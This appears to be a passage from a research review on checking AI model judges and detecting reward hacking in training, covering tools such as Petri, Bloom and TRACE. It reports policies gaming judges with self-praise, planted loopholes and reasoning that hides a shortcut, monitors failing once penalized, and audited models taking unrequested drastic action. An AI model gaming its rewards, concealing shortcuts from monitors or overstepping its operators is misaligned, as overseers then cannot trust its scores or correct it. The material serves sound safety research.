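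*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which followed in December, measures one chosen behavior in depth. Its four stages work out what the behavior involves, invent scenarios, act them out and score the results. Claude Opus 4.1 ran all four stages for the published comparison of 16 models, so any blind spot it has could affect both the scenarios and the scores.

#### Checks on the judges

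Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judges' instructions by studying those two models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the Claude judges. The comparison is good evidence that Opus 4.1 works with these instructions, but weaker evidence that it judges better than other companies' models.

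Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each tested model received 1,086 scores. The release reports no comparison with human labels, so it does not estimate the errors that all three judges share.

A later study, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), did use human labels. The researchers annotated 65 Petri transcripts and found that a judge scoring one trait at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every trait at once. All 65 had already been flagged because the tested model seemed to have noticed the test, so the sample can reveal false alarms but not cases that went unflagged. The researchers also kept the default judge for their overall score of concerning behavior.

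Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two judges whose scores were averaged, disagreed most about whether a model had ignored its operator's rules, for example by skipping a required approval. On one set of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 never scored this fault above 4 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 5 or more 17 times. Opus 5 typically rated the model's conduct in those transcripts as admirable. Opus 5 could be too lenient toward a related model, or GPT-5.6 Sol could be too strict. Human labels on those 17 transcripts would help show which.

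Judges can also differ for reasons other than kinship between models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders of political even-handedness. It suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether paired answers matched in substance and presentation.

#### What the auditor leaves out

The choice of auditor can hide a behavior even when the judge stays the same. Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to behave oddly, such as by becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most auditors, the altered model's average score for growing cheerfulness was about six points higher than the normal model's. With GPT-5 as the auditor, it was about one point higher. Results can also depend on which model writes the questions. When several models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral,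 while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's.

More realistic situations can also reveal faults that cruder ones miss. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. In one standard audit, the system prompt said the model worked for an illegal drug market, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nine requests. In the realistic version, the prompt looked like ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before it caught itself a turn later. Across 149 instructions, it clearly went along with a disguised request or a mistaken user in 4 transcripts from the standard audits and 19 from the realistic ones.

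The realistic audits also left out some tests. GPT-5.5's worst behavior in the standard audits was taking drastic action that nobody had requested, such as contacting a regulator. The realistic audits seldom created the emergencies that triggered this, and the number of transcripts with a high score for such action fell from 13 to 5. A developer who saw only the scores from the realistic audits might conclude that GPT-5.5 was safer than it is.

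Part of the change came from letting the tested model help write its own audit. When criticizing the audits, GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific purpose of the test only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted further from the behavior under study. On ten instructions prone to this drift, the audits went back to testing that behavior when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism, even though GPT-5.5 was still the model being tested.

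Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. But the example commands in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* still use Claude models as both auditor and judge, although users can choose others.

### What a human spot check can find

Spot checks are best at finding wrong answers that the model judge accepted. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, people re-graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 225 answers the judge had accepted, 22 were wrong, and of the 225 it had rejected, 9 were right.

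These numbers do not give a single false-positive rate, because the sample was balanced between accepted and rejected answers. If the judge's error rates within those two groups stay the same, it accepts about 2% of wrong answers when it accepts 20% of a model's answers overall, and about 29% when it accepts 80%. In the 80% case, the judge–truth gap is 7 points. Checking the judge on a weak model can therefore make it look much safer than it would be with a policy that passes most of the time. The people also had the answer key, so they could find mistakes in the grading but not necessarily in the key.

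People also disagree with each other on questions without an answer key. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, had six people label 90 responses, with two people labeling each one. Its judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time and, after correcting for chance, about as much as they agreed with each other. The paper also tested judges from two other companies against the same labels, which is a better check than comparing the judges only with each other.

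Small samples often miss rare faults. If a judge wrongly clears a dangerous transcript in 1% of cases, a random sample of 40 contains no such error about two-thirds of the time. People can also be persuaded, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were.

People reading the transcripts can tell whether the questions are repetitive, unrealistic or off the subject, but not how the model would have answered questions nobody asked. To find out, someone has to add questions from outside the model-written list, such as from real conversations, reported incidents or people who know the subject, and see whether the results change.

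## How exploitation can be detected

To tell real improvement from exploitation, a developer needs information that did not go into the judge's score. Before training, the developer can get some of it by testing the judge and sampling the policy's answers. During training, the developer can measure the answers independently or examine how the policy arrived at them.

### Audits before training

The exposure experiment was also a trial of such an audit. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge every trick string on 471 problems and counted how often it accepted the string as a correct answer. They tested exact strings because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for strings of the same type. To measure how often the starting policy wrote each pattern, they sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number it writes in one of their training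 runs, and sorted them with a program that recognizes the 14 patterns. The audits took about 12 hours on one small data-center GPU.

A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still make up as much as 0.075% of the policy's answers (roughly 3/4,000, at 95% confidence). At 256 answers per step, it would earn an average of at most 0.2 rewards per step, well below the 1.92 at which exploitation began in those experiments. Longer or larger training runs produce more answers, so ruling out the same risk requires a larger sample.

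This audit's main weakness is that it finds only patterns on its list. Lyu and colleagues' program counts a false proof as an ordinary attempt, and searching for fixed strings cannot detect flattery or a plausible arithmetic error.

A developer with an answer key can look for errors without a list. Zhou ranks settings by risk using the share of the untrained policy's answers that are wrong but accepted. This is the judge's false-positive rate multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. It was 51% in the main GSM8K experiment and about 31% when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs. However, this number can hide a rare and dangerous error. In the example with three kinds of answer, it is 7.9%, and the convincing errors that later take over account for one percentage point of that.

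### Comparing the judge with a hidden check

The most direct test during training is to regularly have the policy answer held-out questions that have an answer key, and to track the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy. Zhou takes the key from an independent source and also tracks the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If those two acceptance rates converge, the judge no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

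#### How many answers to check

If the true accuracy is p, the number of answers needed to estimate it within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The required sample size is largest at p = 0.5. For a margin of 3 percentage points, it is 1.96² × 0.25/0.03², or about 1,070. The table gives the margins for this and other sample sizes, including the 128 and 1,319 that Zhou used. The last column gives the margin on the false-positive rate when the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts about half of the wrong answers.

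| Answers checked | Margin on accuracy | Margin on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8.7 points | about 27 points |
| 1,070 | 3.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 1,319 | 2.7 points | 8.5 points |
| 9,600 | 1.0 point | 3.2 points |

The false-positive rate is harder to measure because only wrong answers count toward it, and 1,070 answers from this policy include about 107 wrong ones. A sample large enough to track accuracy may therefore be too small to show that the judge has become easier to fool.

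These margins assume one answer per question. Several answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they add less information. Comparing two separate samples also widens the margin, from 3 points to about 4.2. If a developer checks a healthy run 20 times, about one result will fall outside the 95% margin by chance. Requiring a rise in two consecutive checks, as Lyu and colleagues did, reduces these false alarms.

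The check can also make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues compared their automatic checker with a blind hand audit of 200 answers and found five disagreements. In all five, the answer was correct, but the policy had not put it in the required format. If a policy drifts from the format during training, such a checker will report a gap that does not exist.

#### The unconfirmed part of a rising score

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a hidden check to measure how much of the rise in a judge's pass rate was real. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B as a computer-use agent, a model that operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. Each training run lasted 75 steps, with one of three model judges supplying the reward. They also checked every training attempt against the rules of OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program determines whether the agent completed the task.

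Let J be the pass rate according to the judge and G the pass rate according to the rules. The unconfirmed part of the rise in J is the change in J minus the change in G. The table gives averages over three applications, in percentage points.

| Judge | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed rise | J − G at start | J − G at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
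| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Comparing how a judge's pass rate and the rules' pass rate change during training separates what training added from the bias the judge had at the start. CUAJudge's pass rate rose the most, but the rules confirmed only a sixth of the rise. The gap between its pass rate and the rules' went from negative to positive, so a developer who checked only once, around the crossing point, would have found almost no gap. OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout, so its negative gap would have hidden its small unconfirmed rise.

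An unconfirmed success may still be real, because rules can reject valid solutions. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 cases in which the rules and a model judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the reviewer agreed with the judge in 48. SeekJudge's 4.2 points may therefore include some real successes. But Wan and colleagues had calibrated SeekJudge's score on about 1,000 attempts labeled by the same rules, which probably made the score agree more closely with the rules.

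### Other judges as monitors

When there is no answer key, a developer can use a *held-out judge*, which scores the policy's answers but does not contribute to the reward. If the training judge's pass rate rises much faster than the held-out judge's, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three outside models as the held-out judge to find rubric points the policy had not earned.

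A held-out judge can detect only errors it does not share with the training judge. Zhou's results can be used to estimate how much it would miss. Judging by the acceptance rates in one GSM8K run, the Qwen judge's pass rate rose by about 20 points while accuracy stayed nearly flat. The table shows how much of that rise each possible monitor would have flagged as suspicious.

| Monitor | Change in the monitor's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
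|---|---|---|
| answer key | −1 point | 21 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5 points | 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12 points | 8 points |

With Gemma as the monitor, more than half of the inflation would have looked like real progress. If the monitor had shared all of the training judge's new errors, the unconfirmed rise would have been zero. Liu and colleagues ran into nearly this problem when their gold judge gave top scores to the refusals that cited invented rules.

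Disagreement within a panel of judges has the same weakness. Before self-play, the Qwen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers and Gemma accepted 76%. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 42% of the wrong answers. After self-play, both accepted over 90%, and the expected disagreement on the same assumption falls to 16%. The judges would have agreed more because the policy had learned to fool both. Growing disagreement is a reason to investigate, but a decline could mean either that the answers are improving or that the wrong ones have become more convincing.

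Monitors that look for hacking, rather than grading answers, can also fail together. In coding experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* used one model's judgments to penalize hacking. That model's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

A monitor is more useful if it has information that the training judge lacks, such as the result of running a program or the text of a cited source. Commit-first judging can also help where answers are short enough to match.

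### Reading the policy's reasoning

A *reasoning monitor* is a model that checks the policy's written reasoning for signs of a shortcut. It can catch a shortcut that the policy writes down, even if the final answer looks normal. But the written reasoning may not include the shortcut. Beigi and colleagues compared their policy's written reasoning on programming problems with its answers to direct questions about its solutions. In about a third of the cases where the answers showed that the policy recognized a loophole, the written reasoning did not mention it.

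#### Measuring how early the policy can earn the reward

TRACE, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced, does not depend on what the policy admits. It relies on the observation that taking a shortcut is often easier than solving the problem. A policy that uses a shortcut can often earn the reward after only a little of its reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible solution. The method works as follows:

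1. The policy writes its full reasoning and answer.
2. The developer cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the policy answer immediately each time.
3. The training reward scores these early answers. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues averaged five answers at each point.
4. The developer plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
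5. If the score is higher than the untrained policy's average, the method flags the answer as a hack.

The table shows two invented examples.

| Reasoning kept | Average reward, no shortcut | Average reward, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **TRACE score** | **0.30** | **0.98** |

Both policies earn the full reward in the end, but the first needs most of its reasoning to do so.

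Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on policies that had learned to exploit planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. In one coding task, the prompt contained a solution that the policy was told not to use. In another, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

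One study compared TRACE with reasoning monitors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed hacks and false alarms. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter policy and leaked answers, TRACE reached almost 1.0 on mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor leveled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 soon after hacking began.

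Reading a policy's reasoning can fail to detect exploitation, as the negative-number loophole shows. The policy often worked through the problem normally, so its reasoning looked fine, and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. Its early answers were also negative, which revealed the shortcut. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence did not reveal hacking, since both changed in much the same way whether or not the policy hacked.

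TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody has listed. Wang and colleagues divided answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked problem numbers. Dividing the answers by the reasoning monitor's verdicts did not reveal this loophole.

Reasoning monitors did better when the shortcut itself required calculation. If the leaked answer was an expression the policy had to calculate, the policy tended to write out the calculation, which the monitor could detect. The two methods therefore complement each other.

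TRACE works only when the reasoning contributes to the answer. One small policy stopped writing reasoning once it had learned the "else" trick, so neither method could assess it. On multiple-choice questions, a policy may get an inflated score by guessing early, without exploiting a flaw in the reward. A policy that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem also gets an inflated score. If the untrained policy already uses the shortcut, the threshold starts too high.

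These tests do not show how well TRACE would detect errors that persuade a model judge. TRACE detects saved effort, which is only sometimes a sign of exploitation. A convincing false proof may take as much reasoning as a correct one, in which case its TRACE score would look normal. A policy that flatters can decide to agree with a user immediately, so its score could look suspicious even when the user is right.

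### Classifiers on internal activations

Developers can also look for hacking in the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They record activations from labeled examples and train a simple classifier to distinguish hacking from other behavior. This method does not require the policy to write any reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier on their policy's activations to predict whether the policy would correctly assess a program, anticipate the flawed tests' verdict and identify the loophole. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for these three abilities, and 0.81 to 0.86 for types of exploit left out of its training. Each ability could be detected in the activations four to seven steps before it appeared in the policy's answers to direct questions.

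This early warning depended on a classifier that the researchers built from activations at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied to earlier stages of the run. A developer training a policy for the first time would not have had that classifier at step 22, when the first signal appeared. The classifier might still work in a later run with a similar policy and similar loopholes.

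A warning based on what the policy has learned can also continue after the hacking has mostly stopped, as it did when Beigi and colleagues switched to a complete set of tests. Such a warning is useful for estimating whether hacking could return, but it is a misleading measure of current hacking.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies classifiers to a model's last four layers while the model is writing, which could allow hacking to be detected before the answer is complete. The models in that study were fine-tuned on examples of hacking, so the results do not show whether the method would detect hacks that a policy discovers while training against a judge.

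A classifier trained on examples of hacks can miss a new kind that differs from them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* tested this with a policy that wrote short biographies and earned reward for detail, accuracy and a model judge's rating of quality. The policy learned to invent facts. The classifier caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

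### Tests on policies trained against model judges

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct comparison of detectors on judge-trained policies. It used the six runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a planted bonus, such as one for self-praise or a particular phrase. The detectors received the prompts, rubrics and answers from each run, but no information about which part of the reward came from the bonus.

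A reasoning monitor looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, all of them on medical questions. It missed the same three runs when it was also shown the scores.

The researchers also built an agent that could choose which steps to inspect, compare early answers with late ones and run its own statistics. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking in all six runs, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average.

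The agents' advantage probably came from comparing answers across the run. A medical answer that ends with good wishes looks harmless by itself, but it becomes suspicious when almost every high-scoring answer ends that way and few did at the start. The reasoning monitor judged each step separately and read only 48 answers in total.

All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a normal run. The planted features were also fairly conspicuous. A policy that gradually becomes vaguer or more flattering would leave less obvious traces. A change in style can also be an improvement, so someone still has to decide whether a change the agent finds made the answers worse.

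### Using a detector in training

If a developer penalizes whatever a working detector flags, the detector ends up in the same position as the judge, because the policy then gets more reward for answers that the detector misses.

Suppose that before training, 90% of a policy's answers are honest and score 0.8, while 10% are hacks that score 1. A monitor catches 99% of the hacks and flags no honest answers. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, training at β = 0.05 without the monitor makes 86% of the answers hacks. If every flagged hack scores 0 instead, only 6% of the answers are hacks, but the monitor misses almost all of them. At β = 0.02, undetected hacks make up 96% of the answers, and the monitor still flags almost nothing.

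The penalty can therefore be worthwhile, but the monitor can no longer measure whether the penalty worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy once it influenced the reward. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the policy could not learn a pattern in random mistakes. Google's small Gemini run showed a similar effect on written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a policy to hack while keeping its scores low.

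Developers put some optimization pressure even on a hidden check if they use it to choose between training runs. Picking the run with the highest hidden-check score out of 20 is a form of best-of-n selection, so that run's score will be somewhat too high. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training, and developers can avoid it by reserving a second set of questions for the final measurement.

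### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before training | a list of patterns, access to judge and policy | listed tricks that the policy already writes | unlisted tricks, plausible errors | 46 runs with one small policy, nearly all with planted patterns |
| Hidden check | an answer key or program, about 1,070 answers for a 3-point margin | any accepted error that the key exposes | faults outside the key, small changes | several judge-trained policies, in mathematics, code and computer use |
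| Held-out judge or panel | other models that do not affect the reward | errors that fool only the training judge | errors that the judges share | judge-trained policies, with widely varying results |
| Reasoning monitor | written reasoning | shortcuts that the policy mentions | shortcuts that it leaves out | planted loopholes; missed three of six judge-trained runs |
| TRACE | reasoning that the answer depends on, many extra samples | shortcuts that save effort | errors that take as much work as a right answer | planted loopholes in mathematics and code |
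| Activation classifier | access to the network, labeled examples | hacks that resemble the examples, even if unstated | new kinds of hack | mostly code, with weaker results on biographies |
| Agent reading training logs | answers from the whole run | patterns that spread during training | gradual or unfamiliar changes in quality | six judge-trained runs with planted bonuses |

### Tasks without an answer key

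The hidden check gives the clearest evidence, but it is unavailable for most essays and advice. A stronger judge can only partly replace it. In *Checking the Checkers*, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would score 50%.

Parts of an open-ended answer may still be checkable. A program can count words or confirm that a quotation appears in its source, and a person can verify a sample of factual claims. These checks would have exposed some of the exploits that fooled model judges, including the refusals to write an essay of at least 350 words. They would not show whether an answer's advice was wise or its tone was flattering.

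A developer can also test the policy on related tasks that have a reliable check. In the instruction-following experiment with a bonus for self-praise, the trained policy scored 23.7% on a benchmark that checks compliance with instructions, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares the answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5% against 8.5%. The compliance benchmark showed that the self-praising policy was worse at following instructions, but could not show why.

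For the remaining qualities, the best available check is to have knowledgeable people compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. These people can be persuaded too, and their time is expensive. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the trained policy's win rate is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but not a slow decline.
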